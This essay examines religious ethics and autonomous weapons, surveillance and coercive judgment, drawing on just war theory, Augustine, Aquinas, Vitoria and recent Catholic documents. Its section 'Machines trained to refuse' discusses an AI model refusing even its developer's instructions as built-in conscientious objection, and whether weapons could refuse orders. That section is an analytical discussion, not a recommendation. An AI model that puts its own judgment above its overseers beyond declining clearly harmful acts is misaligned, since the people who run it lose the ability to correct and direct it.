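# Religious Ethics and the Delegation of Killing, Surveillance and Coercion to Machines

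## Autonomous weapons, algorithmic surveillance and the traditions that judge them

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Navies have used simple ones for decades, and better sensors and machine learning now let armed forces use them against more kinds of targets in more kinds of places. Police forces, courts and border agencies use related software to identify people to stop, detain or turn away. Both practices raise questions that religious thinkers were asking long before computers: who may kill or judge, on whose authority, how sure that person must be, and who is responsible for a wrongful death.

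### Weapons that select their targets

The definition above follows a 2023 directive of the US Department of Defense. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same one in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). In the ICRC's account, a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, movement, shape, speed or radio signals, and it fires when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered US naval service in 1980, finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without crew input during the engagement. More than twenty other states have bought it, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer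 Aurel Sari.

Armed forces now generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a human supervisor can nearly always intervene. The ICRC also sees militaries investing in swarms, offensive weapons and a wider range of targets. The religious arguments mainly concern these developments, since destroying a missile kills nobody.

A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon. With the American MQ-9 Reaper, a crew on the ground watches through the aircraft's cameras, chooses what to strike and releases the weapon. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops draws the same contrast in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). The contrast holds only while the radio link works. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) uses the phrase "last mile targeting" to describe a weapon with limited autonomy losing its operator and completing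 the attack alone. A person has still selected the target if the pilot had already picked out a particular tank and the drone merely follows it, but the machine selects the target if the drone loses contact and looks for any tank.

Landmines are harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons. The Russian POM-3, for example, detonates when its seismic sensor registers footsteps. Nobody chooses the victim at the moment of the explosion, so the ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. A mine differs from newer systems in degree. It stays where soldiers put it, does not search for targets, and may have a target profile as crude as a weight or a vibration. The likeness is useful for moral argument because people have been killing strangers with unattended devices for a very long time, and the traditions have had the chance to think about it.

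A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or suspects to a person who formally decides, and is not itself a weapon. Israel's Habsora is a much-discussed example. According to reports Sari cites, it cross-checks telephone, imagery and location data, for example to confirm that a flagged phone is at a given address, and then passes the match to a human analyst. At least one human decision always comes between such a system's output and the use of force, but Sari notes that some systems leave the operator little to do except confirm. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) observe that reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine have drawn policymakers' attention to these systems, after a decade in which diplomats talked mostly about autonomous weapons.

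Even with a fully autonomous weapon, people do much of the selecting. Sari shows this from NATO doctrine, where targets are chosen by narrowing down. Political leaders decide which kinds of target may be attacked, analysts develop candidates, reviewers check that each is a lawful military objective, commanders rank the ones that pass, and someone must positively identify the target before firing. An autonomous weapon takes over only a late part of this process. Its operator sets a category of target and an area, but the weapon determines which vehicle or person in that category it strikes.

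The UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has had to decide how much a person can set in advance before a weapon no longer counts as autonomous. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the group provisionally agreed that a weapon still meets the definition even if a human operator has set the parameters of the target. Nearly 130 countries accepted a final wording in September 2026, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that talks in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to an unofficial UN transcript, the group's chair said the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. The chair counted a particular formation identified by the attackers as a specific group of targets, but not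 a class of objects within which the system determines what to attack. On that reading, a piloted drone that can also find and attack targets on its own would seem to be an autonomous weapon even when its pilot never loses contact.

### Coercive judgment

States also use force short of killing, based on judgments about people. "Coercive judgment" covers four such acts, and software now has a part in each: flagging someone as a suspect, predicting who will commit a crime or where, detaining someone, and refusing someone entry to a country.

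London's Metropolitan Police use cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist, and officers decide whether to stop anyone who matches. Until 2019, Chicago police scored individuals on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. Judges in some American courts decide whether to release or jail a defendant after weighing a score from one to six for the likelihood that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The US travel authorisation system, ESTA, automatically screens visitors from visa-free countries, and travellers it rejects must apply for a visa at a consulate.

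These tools differ from weapons. Most are decision-support systems under the definition above, with an official who can in principle disagree. The harm is also usually reversible, and the person harmed survives and can complain. But in both cases, software matches a person against a profile and force follows. The campaign groups PAX, a Dutch peace organisation with roots in the churches, and Privacy International argue in the latter's *When algorithms go to war* that the same technologies drive targeting in war and mass surveillance by states.

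### The just war criteria

Just war theory is a set of moral criteria, largely Christian in origin, for when war may be waged (jus ad bellum) and how it may be fought (jus in bello). Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, held that a just war required the authority of a ruler, a just cause and a right intention. Later writers added the other criteria and sorted them all into these two groups.

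When war may be waged (*jus ad bellum*):

- Legitimate authority: only those charged with the common good may order the use of force.
- Just cause: there must be a grave wrong to stop or put right, which in modern church teaching nearly always means aggression.
- Right intention: those who fight must seek a just peace, and must not act from hatred, greed or love of domination.
- Last resort: other means of stopping the wrong must have failed, or be futile.
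- Prospect of success: rulers may not spend lives on a war that has no serious chance of achieving its aim.
- Proportionality of the war: the evils it brings must not outweigh the evil it removes.

How war may be fought (*jus in bello*):

- Distinction, or discrimination: soldiers may attack only combatants and military objects.
- Proportionality of the attack: the harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the good that the attack seeks.
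- Necessity, which some writers list separately: an attacker may use no more force than the military aim requires.

Engineers can at least try to build a machine that meets the requirements of distinction and proportionality, which concern what an attack does, whereas authority and intention concern whoever carries it out. A weapon that never hit a civilian would satisfy distinction but leave open whether anyone with proper authority had intended a particular death. Much of the religious case against autonomous weapons depends on that question, as does much of the reply, which is that a commander's authority and intention are enough.

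Catholics themselves disagree about how useful the framework still is, and Leo XIV has questioned its validity for modern warfare, according to Catholic News Service's *What Pope Leo thinks about 'just war' theory*. Other religions have their own rules, which do not match the list exactly. The rabbis of the Mishnah distinguished commanded wars from wars of choice, for which a king needed the consent of a court of seventy-one. Classical Muslim jurists forbade the killing of women and children who took no part in the fighting. The *Laws of Manu*, an ancient Hindu code, bars a warrior from striking an enemy who flees or joins his hands in surrender. Buddhists start from a precept against taking any life, which makes a theory of permissible war harder to formulate.

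### What a religious statement binds, and whom

Religious bodies have produced many documents on military and police technology. These documents differ in who issued them and in what they require of believers, so not all of them can be taken as "what the religion teaches."

An encyclical is a papal teaching letter of high but not infallible authority. JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* ranks encyclicals among the most significant teaching documents a pope can issue. Catholics owe such teaching a serious assent of mind and will, even where the pope defines no dogma. Theologians commonly distinguish an encyclical's moral principles from its assessments of fact, on which a Catholic with good reasons may differ. This matters to Catholic officers and engineers who accept that human life is sacred but doubt the information a pope has been given about a weapon. Non-Catholics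 are not bound by an encyclical and can judge it by its arguments.

A note from a Vatican office, or dicastery, ranks lower. The dicasteries work under the pope, and his approval gives a note on doctrine its weight as part of the Church's teaching, but the note remains the text of the office that signed it.

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, takes part in UN diplomacy and can submit working papers as states do. A working paper sets out what its sponsor wants, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) files such papers as the work of their sponsors. Its page for the 2026 expert meetings lists papers from Egypt, Türkiye, the ICRC and a private association under the names of those who submitted them, apart from the group's final report. A working paper is not a form of church teaching. It does not bind governments, and it binds Catholics only where it repeats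 teaching that is already binding.

In Judaism, a responsum is a rabbi's written answer to a question of halakha, the religious law based on the Bible and Talmud and developed in codes and later rulings. It guides the person who asked. Judaism has no pope, so a responsum's wider influence depends on the author's learning and on whether other rabbis accept the reasoning. In the American Conservative movement, a law committee votes on responsa, and local rabbis may choose among the positions it approves.

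The Islamic counterpart is the fatwa, a qualified jurist's opinion on a point of law. Unlike a judge's verdict, it is not enforceable, and a Sunni who finds one unpersuasive can consult another scholar. Most Twelver Shia Muslims follow a senior living jurist of their choice and treat that jurist's rulings as binding.

Protestant churches often state their positions in resolutions, which record the view of the delegates who voted. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, cannot impose a resolution on its congregations, because each governs itself. Hindus and Buddhists mostly lack bodies that could pass such resolutions, so arguments from those traditions rest on texts and on the standing of individual teachers.

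Two Catholic documents matter most to the present debate. *Antiqua et Nova* ("old and new", 2025) is a note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence from the Vatican's dicasteries for doctrine and for culture and education. Pope Francis approved it on 14 January 2025, and it is dated 28 January. It is meant especially for those who hand on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but also for a broader public. The doctrine office often issues notes to correct errors, but a commentator observes in *AI and the Vatican* that this one has a different purpose.

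*Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") is the weightier text because it is an encyclical, Leo XIV's first. It is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. The pope signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour and capital, and the Vatican published it on 25 May (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

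### Tool, delegate or neither

Writers on these machines shift between describing them as tools and as delegates. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* calls generative AI "a tool, not a person", but elsewhere holds users of AI responsible for "the power they have delegated". The ICRC's legal paper insists that a human always makes the decision to attack, yet its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns of "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". Neither body is necessarily contradicting itself, because a person can delegate a task and remain responsible for it. But tools and delegates raise different moral questions, and it matters in practice whether a machine that selects a target is a tool or a delegate.

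If an autonomous weapon is a tool, the killing is wholly the user's act, as a shot is the archer's, and nothing forbids the weapon as such. The user must have authority, a right intention and sufficient certainty about a target that the machine has yet to find. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can meet these requirements. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The ICRC expects the user to complete the legal assessment before launch. Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns the actual person or object attacked, and that nobody can fully meet it while that target is still unknown.

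If the machine is a delegate, the question becomes whether the power may be handed to it at all. Some powers cannot be delegated, and a delegate must ordinarily understand the task, be fit to carry it out and be able to answer for it. Someone who thinks a machine meets none of these conditions has a reason to reject the delegation itself, however accurate the weapon. A defender of such weapons must either show that a machine can meet the conditions or deny that any delegation took place.

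The remaining possibility is that an autonomous weapon is neither a tool nor a delegate. On this view, it is more than a tool because it determines who dies, but less than a delegate because it cannot accept a duty. Older law covers similar cases. In the book of Exodus, the owner of an ox that gores or a pit left open must pay for the harm, but is not treated as having struck the blow. It is doubtful that these rules can extend to a weapon. If they cannot, there may be a responsibility gap, where a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be held to answer for it.

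## Legitimate authority: whether a machine can be authorised to kill

In most religious writing on war, whether a killing counts as murder depends partly on who ordered it. A soldier or an executioner may kill where a private citizen may not. Theologians therefore had to explain how permission to kill passes from a ruler to the person who carries out the order, and when that person must decline. Their explanations are the main religious source for deciding whether an autonomous weapon is a tool or a delegate.

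### Killing on another's authority

The most quoted explanation comes from Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa in the early fifth century. In *The City of God*, he allows two exceptions to the commandment against killing. One is a just law that applies generally, such as one under which magistrates execute criminals. The other is a command that God gives to a particular person for a time, as when God told Abraham to sacrifice his son. He holds that anyone who kills outside these exceptions is guilty of murder. Augustine compares the person who kills under orders to a sword in the hand of its user. In one English translation, such a person "is not himself responsible for the death he deals". The Latin is stronger. It means that he does not himself kill, so the killing belongs to whoever gave the order.

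In *Contra Faustum Manichaeum*, Augustine defends the wars of the Old Testament against the Manichaeans, a rival religious movement. He leaves the decision to go to war to the monarch and the duty of carrying it out to the soldiers. He argues that a just man may serve under an ungodly king, and that the king may be guilty of giving a wicked order while the soldier remains innocent, because the soldier's position obliges him to obey. In *Letter XLVII*, Augustine permits killing only to a soldier or public official who defends others under a lawful commission "and in the manner becoming his office".

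Swift (1973), in *Augustine on War and Killing*, rejects the conclusion of several modern scholars that Augustine's soldier was an automaton with no moral responsibility. He points to a clause that two of them omitted when quoting the passage on the ungodly king. In it Augustine describes a soldier whose orders certainly do not break God's commands, or who cannot be certain whether they do. Swift concedes that the Latin is ambiguous, but reads the clause as limiting obedience. If he is right, a soldier who knows that an order is wicked has no excuse for obeying it.

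Authority is the first of Aquinas's three conditions for a just war. A private person may not start a war because he can take his claim to a superior's court, whereas rulers have the care of the whole community (Liberty Fund's *St. Thomas Aquinas discusses the three conditions for a just war*). Aquinas reasons similarly about executions in the question on *Homicide* in the *Summa Theologiae*. A physician may amputate a limb because someone has entrusted the patient's health to him, and only those entrusted with the community's safety may put wrongdoers to death. Aquinas then quotes Augustine's comparison of a person who kills under orders to a sword, and explains that the person by whose authority a thing is done is the one who does it. Yet a few pages later he says the executioner should disobey a sentence that contains an "intolerable error", since otherwise the men who executed the martyrs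 would have an excuse. Where the injustice is not obvious, the executioner may proceed, because he has no power to review his superior's judgment.

In *The Second Relectio*, a sixteenth-century lecture prompted by Spain's conquests in the Americas, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria worked out in more detail who must refuse to fight. He asks whether subjects may go to war without questioning the order, as Roman lictors enforced a magistrate's decree. His first answer is that a subject who is convinced that a war is unjust may not serve, even if the prince commands it, because "no one can authorize the killing of an innocent person". This holds even if the subject is mistaken, since acting against conscience is a sin. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius later included a similar rule in *De iure belli ac pacis*.

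Vitoria expects much more scrutiny from the powerful than from ordinary soldiers. Members of the prince's council must examine whether a war's cause is just, because they could prevent the war. He argues that common soldiers may rely on a war that public authority has declared after public deliberation, since a state cannot explain every decision to everyone and nobody would listen to the soldiers' objections anyway. But he holds that ignorance does not excuse them when the injustice is obvious, and gives the example of the soldiers who crucified Christ on Pilate's order.

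The theologian Adrian of Utrecht, later Pope Adrian VI, held that a soldier who doubts whether a war is just, without being convinced that it is unjust, must stay at home, because by fighting he would risk mortal sin. Vitoria replies that Adrian confuses doubt about whether the war is just with doubt about whether the soldier may fight in it. A lictor may doubt whether a judgment is just and still be certain that he must carry it out. Soldiers can be in the same position, and a state that had to resolve all their doubts before it could fight would be in grave danger.

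Hindu scripture has a close parallel to the sword. In the Bhagavad Gita, the warrior Arjuna refuses to fight his own relatives and teachers, and his charioteer, the god Krishna, argues with him. In verse 11.33, Krishna tells Arjuna that his enemies are already dead by divine arrangement and that he can be "but an instrument in the fight", in Prabhupada's translation (*Bhagavad Gita 11.33*). The medieval theologian Ramanuja explains the phrase as "just like a weapon in My hand" (Ramanujacharya, *Srimad Bhagavad Gita*). But Arjuna has already put down his bow once, and near the end of the poem Krishna tells him to think over everything he has heard and then do as he wishes. The command also comes directly from God, which makes it more like Augustine's special commission than a ruler's order, so it is hard to see how a government could invoke it.

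### The dilemma

With these texts in hand, a critic of autonomous weapons can state the problem of authority as an argument:

1. Nobody may kill in war without authority from those charged with the common good.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills, it is either its user's instrument or its user's delegate.
3. If it is an instrument, the user does the killing and has delegated nothing. The user's own authority must then cover the death.
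4. If the weapon selects the target, it acts as a delegate, because it settles something that the user left open.
5. Only a person subject to law and conscience can hold delegated authority to kill.
6. A machine is not such a person.
7. So a weapon that selects its own target kills without authority.

The texts support the fifth premise better than the image of the sword suggests. Augustine's soldier, Aquinas's executioner and Vitoria's subject can all do wrong by obeying, and must sometimes refuse. A duty to refuse makes sense only for someone who can recognise a wicked order. Charles Camosy, a moral theologian, makes a similar point in The Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*, an interview about a brief that he and other Catholic scholars filed in an American lawsuit over military AI. He says that lethal decisions "require genuine moral agency and accountability",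 and that algorithms cannot be morally responsible for them.

Some philosophers and engineers require less of a machine before they count it as an agent or a delegate. According to *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), people can rationally treat a machine as an agent if the reasons it gives explain its behaviour, even where its algorithms explain the same behaviour. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a machine need not be a person to be a delegate, as long as someone keeps the authority to revoke or override its goals. By this standard, a driverless car is its owner's delegate if the owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

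Neither account refutes the fifth premise. A parent can delegate the shopping to a child but cannot delegate a vote, however competent the child is. Similarly, showing that a machine can be an agent, or can carry out a delegated task, does not show that it can hold a power to kill. The second account may even help the critic, because it implies that a weapon nobody can recall or override is no longer anyone's delegate. A ruler would then have difficulty explaining on whose authority it goes on killing.

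A defender of the weapons does better to reject the fourth premise by denying that any delegation takes place. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes the sensing, classifying and firing parts of an autonomous weapon as carrying out processes within limits that people have set. On this view, calling the weapon an agent only hides the human chain of authorisation behind it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) likewise sets a standard for agency that only science-fiction machines would meet. If these papers are right, the user always does the killing, and the critic has to show that the user lacks the authority to do it.

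Lawyers also have to choose between treating the machine as a weapon and treating it as a combatant. A weapon is lawful if someone can use it lawfully, whereas the law expects a combatant to tell soldiers from civilians himself. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, shows that both sides of the debate over a ban use both standards. Campaigners for a ban describe the machines as soldiers without mercy but cite earlier bans on weapons as precedents, while their opponents defend the machines as lawful weapons and also praise them as soldiers who never tire or take revenge. Crootof accepts that the best analogy may depend on the question. Still, a believer who treats the machine as only a weapon when discussing authority, but as a more scrupulous soldier when discussing civilians, should explain why.

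### A missile, a mine, a loitering munition and a dog

A guided missile poses no problem for the argument. Crootof classes most "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, because a person must still act before the missile can select or attack a target. The pilot chooses the target, and the missile works out its own path to it. On Aquinas's principle, the ruler acts through both the pilot and the missile.

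The landmine is a harder case. Crootof does not think a simple mine selects anything, because it responds predictably to a preset trigger. That makes it an instrument, and whoever laid it does the killing. But the soldier who laid it never judged that killing this particular person was permissible, and the ruler had authorised him to kill enemies, not anyone who happened to walk past. Showing that an autonomous weapon is only an instrument is therefore at most a partial defence of it, since an instrument can still kill someone whom nobody had authority to kill.

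Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It looks for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them, and Crootof classes it as a true autonomous weapon. The critic can point out that if a sergeant sent a soldier to destroy whatever radars he found, we would say he had left the choice to the soldier. The defender can answer, with good reason, that commanders have always authorised attacks on whole classes of target. Vitoria lets soldiers in the heat of battle kill all who resist, without distinguishing among them, and an archer shooting into a line of infantry does not know which man the arrow will strike. If the ruler's authority already extends to every enemy radar, the Harpy makes no decision that needs separate authorisation.

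This answer works for a munition that targets radars, because a radar's signal is strong evidence of what it is and does. It works much less well for a munition that targets people. A man can go from resisting to running away or trying to surrender in seconds. The commander cannot know before launch which he will be doing, so someone would have to judge it at the time.

The fourth premise is false as it stands, because a living creature can select whom to attack and still be an instrument. The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons* (2017) calls the dog "man's oldest autonomous weapon" and traces its use in battle to about 600 BC, when King Alyattes in Anatolia set his strongest dogs on invaders. A dog let loose on an enemy picks its victim in a fuller sense than any munition does, yet nobody supposes that Alyattes delegated royal authority to his dogs. Aquinas's account of animals explains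 why. He writes that they lack the reason to act from themselves and always act "from another" by natural impulse, which is why people may use them.

The comparison between dogs and machines has weaknesses. Crootof thinks it exaggerates a machine's capacity for self-determined action, and finds almost no law on animal combatants to borrow from. Baker (2021), in *The Robot Dogs of War*, nevertheless prefers military dogs and mercenaries to science fiction as comparisons for autonomous weapons. Dogs and mercenaries fall on opposite sides of the dilemma, since only a mercenary can accept a commission. Control also matters. A handler normally keeps a dog within call, and a dog attacks one person at a time. Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* offers the US Navy's dolphins and sea lions as a model of control over autonomous systems, but these animals work in teams with human trainers, mainly to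 find mines, and carry no weapons.

The critic can repair the argument by dropping the claim that the machine takes over anyone's authority. The objection would then be that nobody with the necessary authority has judged that the person who dies may be killed. This version applies to the landmine and to the munition that searches for people, but not to the guided missile. It does not depend on any theory of what machines are.

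The objection about authority is strongest when a machine would start the fighting. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, considers a system that a state deploys in peacetime to watch for threats and attack them with no human involved. He doubts that hostilities started this way can meet the requirement of proper authority. A government might reply that it had decided in advance when to fight, but this reply is weak by Vitoria's standard, which requires rulers to examine the causes of a war with great care and listen to those who oppose it. No council can do this for a quarrel that has not yet arisen.

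The objection from legitimate authority largely does not apply to automatic missile defences. Vitoria holds that anyone, even a private person, may repel an attack as it happens without authorisation. A ship's crew therefore needs no commission to shoot down incoming missiles, whether by hand or by switching on an automatic gun.

### Obedience and refusal

Augustine's comparison seems at first to favour the machine. If a soldier under lawful orders adds nothing of his own to the killing, a weapon that has no grudges and never exceeds its instructions suits the role better than any human. A Christian ruler could then use it with an easier conscience than he could use an army.

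But Augustine needed to compare the soldier to a sword only because they differ. In his Latin, the man who kills under orders "owes service" to the one who commands, which a sword cannot do. That duty has limits, which Augustine marks with the clause about God's commands and Aquinas with the executioner who must disobey. Vitoria goes furthest, blaming the soldiers at the crucifixion for following Pilate's order. A machine built to comply would also have carried out that order, and nobody at the cross could have been blamed for doing so.

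Defenders of autonomous weapons can rightly say that nobody has ever expected a bomb to refuse an order, and that the officer who launches it can still refuse, however sophisticated the weapon becomes. This answers the objection where a machine is simply a better weapon in a soldier's hands, but it is less convincing where machines replace the soldiers. If one officer can launch a thousand munitions to do what once took a thousand riflemen, a ruler who gives a wicked order needs only one person to obey it instead of a thousand. Vitoria expected rulers to ignore the protests of common soldiers, but he was thinking of individual objectors, and a ruler cannot so easily ignore a whole army that refuses to shoot.

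The officer's freedom must also extend to the killing itself. Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, of the Holy See's mission to the UN in Geneva, make this point in their editorial for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*. They ask whether a combat machine would hold a place in the military hierarchy, and who in the chain of command could then oppose its "decisions". They argue that no political or military leader may enter a situation that obliges him to accept results he "would not have consented to in conscience". Their main concern is machines that learn or reprogram themselves without supervision, and they do not reject weapons that a person continues to supervise. The principle has little effect on weapons whose results the user can foresee, but it rules out launching a weapon when the user will learn only afterwards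 whom it has killed.

### Machines trained to refuse

Engineers no longer build every machine to comply. Anthropic, an American AI company, publishes a "constitution" that sets out how its model Claude should behave. Lawfare notes that Claude may refuse even Anthropic's own instructions if it judges them sufficiently unethical, and concludes that "conscientious objection is built directly into the system". A passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lets the model keep its reasons to itself but requires it to be open about not helping. A weapon with similar training might decline to fire on a crowd of unarmed people, and so might seem to have the capacity for conscientious refusal that a sword lacks.

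A machine's refusal to fire on a crowd could protect the people in it as well as a soldier's refusal would. It might protect them better, since a machine doesn't fear a court martial or worry about letting down comrades. Anyone who values refusal mainly because it prevents wrongful deaths has good reason to want weapons that can refuse.

Vitoria also values a soldier's refusal because it protects his integrity. A soldier who wrongly believes a war unjust must still refuse to fight, because he would sin by doing what he believes to be murder. This duty holds even when his refusal helps nobody. If a weapon wrongly classified a lawful attack as a massacre and declined to fire, its owner would report a fault, and no one would say that the weapon had been bound to decline. A machine's refusal is valuable when it is correct, as a safety catch is, but on present evidence nothing in the machine corresponds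 to the conscience that Vitoria wanted to protect. Someone who thinks a model could have a conscience will disagree, but would then have to ask whether a state may conscript it.

Training a machine to refuse does not by itself make the refusal spurious. Parents, priests and drill sergeants also shape a soldier's conscience, and we do not usually discount it for that reason. A stronger reason for doubt is that a government that owns a model may be able to retrain it not to refuse, or buy another that does not, whereas a prince planning an unjust war cannot remove his conscripts' scruples before he gives the order. The model's refusals would then restrain a government only if it chose to accept them.

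The people who build and supply the machines can refuse in the ordinary human sense. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of War (formerly Defense) in 2025. By Camosy's account, it later refused to lift its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of American citizens. The government moved to cut ties and label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. EPPC's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* urges AI companies in general to insist that a human authorise any use of deadly force.

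Aquinas assigns the care of the common good to rulers, which gives some support to officials who may object that a private company should not decide how a state fights. But a company can refuse to take part in a killing without claiming the right to order one, and Vitoria requires even the humblest subject to refuse when convinced that the killing is unjust. Engineers and officers who decide what a weapon will treat as a target have less excuse than his foot soldiers for leaving the question of justice to others, because they, like the prince's councillors, can examine it before anyone dies. Vitoria holds that a person who could and should have prevented a wrong shares in it.

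## Moral judgment and right intention: whether a machine can decide rightly

In *Of Judgment*, a question in the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that a lawful judgment of another person must come from an inclination to justice, be made with authority, and follow "the right ruling of prudence". He calls a judgment perverted if it goes against justice, usurped if the judge has no authority, and rash if the judge has no solid evidence about a doubtful or hidden matter. He adds that a judge's lack of justice or knowledge is a personal failing and does not amount to usurpation. The objection about judgment is therefore separate from the one about authority, because a machine's judgments might lack justice and prudence even if a state authorized it to make them.

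### Prudence and particular cases

Aquinas uses "prudence" to mean practical wisdom, the virtue of reasoning well about what to do in the case at hand, rather than caution, its ordinary English sense. He counts military prudence as one of its kinds. In his account, a judge needs both justice, which inclines him to decide rightly, and prudence, through which he pronounces the decision.

People need prudence because rules do not settle every case. Aquinas holds that even good laws sometimes fail, and that a judge should then follow equity, meaning what the lawgiver was trying to achieve, rather than the letter of the law. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint have orders to fire on any car that does not stop, and a car carrying a terrified family rolls towards them as the driver pumps the brakes. A prudent soldier sees that the order was never meant for this car. Many modern philosophers agree that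 rules are not enough, and reject what *On Controllability of AI* (2020) calls the codifiability thesis, the view that someone with no moral education could apply the true moral theory competently just by following its rules.

Aquinas was writing about judges, so his three conditions apply most directly to coercive judgments, such as detaining a suspect. A soldier who shoots at an enemy is not passing sentence on him, since soldiers may attack combatants who have done nothing wrong personally. The conditions still extend fairly naturally to decisions in war about whether a man is a fighter or has just surrendered, because a mistake there can kill a person whom nobody may attack.

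Aquinas allows a judge who is secretly guilty of serious sins to pronounce judgment "with humility and fear" if duty urgently requires it, so his first condition cannot mean that only the virtuous may judge. A critic of machines who reads it that way would also disqualify most courts and every army.

### The argument in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV applies similar ideas to artificial intelligence in paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. His reasoning can be laid out in six steps:

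1. A decision to kill someone, or to do something else that cannot be undone, calls for moral judgment.
2. Moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person.
3. Artificial systems have none of these.
4. So artificial systems cannot make moral judgments.
5. Nobody may entrust a decision that calls for moral judgment to something that cannot make one.
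6. So nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems.

The second and third premises are Leo's own. The first and fifth link them to his conclusion, and most of the disagreement with military engineers is about the first and fifth.

The paragraph ends by endorsing efforts to instil values and sound judgment in AI, which is surprising after a denial that AI can judge. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine must make its own moral judgments to be both generally intelligent and good. If so, Leo is asking for something he has just called impossible. More charitably, he may want machines to behave as a person of sound judgment would, without supposing that they judge. His prohibition also covers only lethal and irreversible decisions. A model that does other work, such as advising a nurse or sorting benefit claims, will do less harm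 if its developers have trained it well, whether or not it is judging.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* reaches the same conclusion from a theory of intelligence. It holds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person and develops through bodily experience, emotion and relationships. Machine "intelligence" is functional, meaning that people credit a system with it for producing suitable responses, regardless of how it does so. According to the note, only a human being can hear the voice of conscience and discern with prudence what good is possible in a situation. It quotes Pope Francis's distinction between a machine, which "makes a technical choice among several possibilities", and human beings, who can decide in their hearts. On weapons, it repeats his statement that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

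This account depends on more assumptions than Leo's. Someone who doubts that intelligence requires a body or a soul can still agree with Leo that whoever decides on a killing should have a conscience and recognise the victim as a person. *Antiqua et Nova* is also unclear about whether machines' limits are permanent. The main text says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which suggests that a later system might. But a footnote rules this out by saying that even a future general AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain functional in nature.

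Debates about machine judgment often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Machines judge badly. They make more mistakes than people would, or worse ones.
- Machines do not judge at all. Even a correct output from a machine is not a moral judgment.
- Good results would not cure the fault. Leaving the decision to a machine would be wrong even if fewer innocent people died.

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) finds that nearly every critique centres on the objection that these weapons are not human, and he challenges that objection. His examples show that it covers different claims. Some critics predict that machines will never comply with the laws of war because they lack understanding and compassion. Others say that a decision to kill requires a combatant who suffers psychologically and risks sacrifice, a requirement that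 machines could not meet by becoming more accurate.

### Whether machines judge badly

The best-known case for machines comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army helped fund. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he argues that robots could eventually keep the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at. It can have better sensors than human eyes and combine information from more sources. It does not get angry or afraid. Arkin also thinks it could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. He gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

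The comparison depends on how soldiers behave. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin draws on a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, published by the US Army Surgeon General's office in 2006. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, for example by needlessly hitting them or damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Just over half of the soldiers (55%) and two in five marines said they would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

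Arkin does not expect machines to be perfect. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues on his behalf that they need only do better than the average human soldier. He also does not think that engineers must reproduce the full range of human moral faculties. He relies on "bounded morality", which he defines in a later article as keeping to moral standards within the situations for which a system was designed. For example, a robot that clears a minefield of enemy vehicles would not need to know how to comfort a widow.

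The survey shows that soldiers often fall short ethically, but it cannot show that machines would do better. Most of the mistreatment it records did not involve killing, and several of its most alarming figures concern attitudes rather than conduct. Arkin's system was a prototype that his laboratory had tested only in simulation, and he listed target discrimination among the "daunting problems remaining". He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

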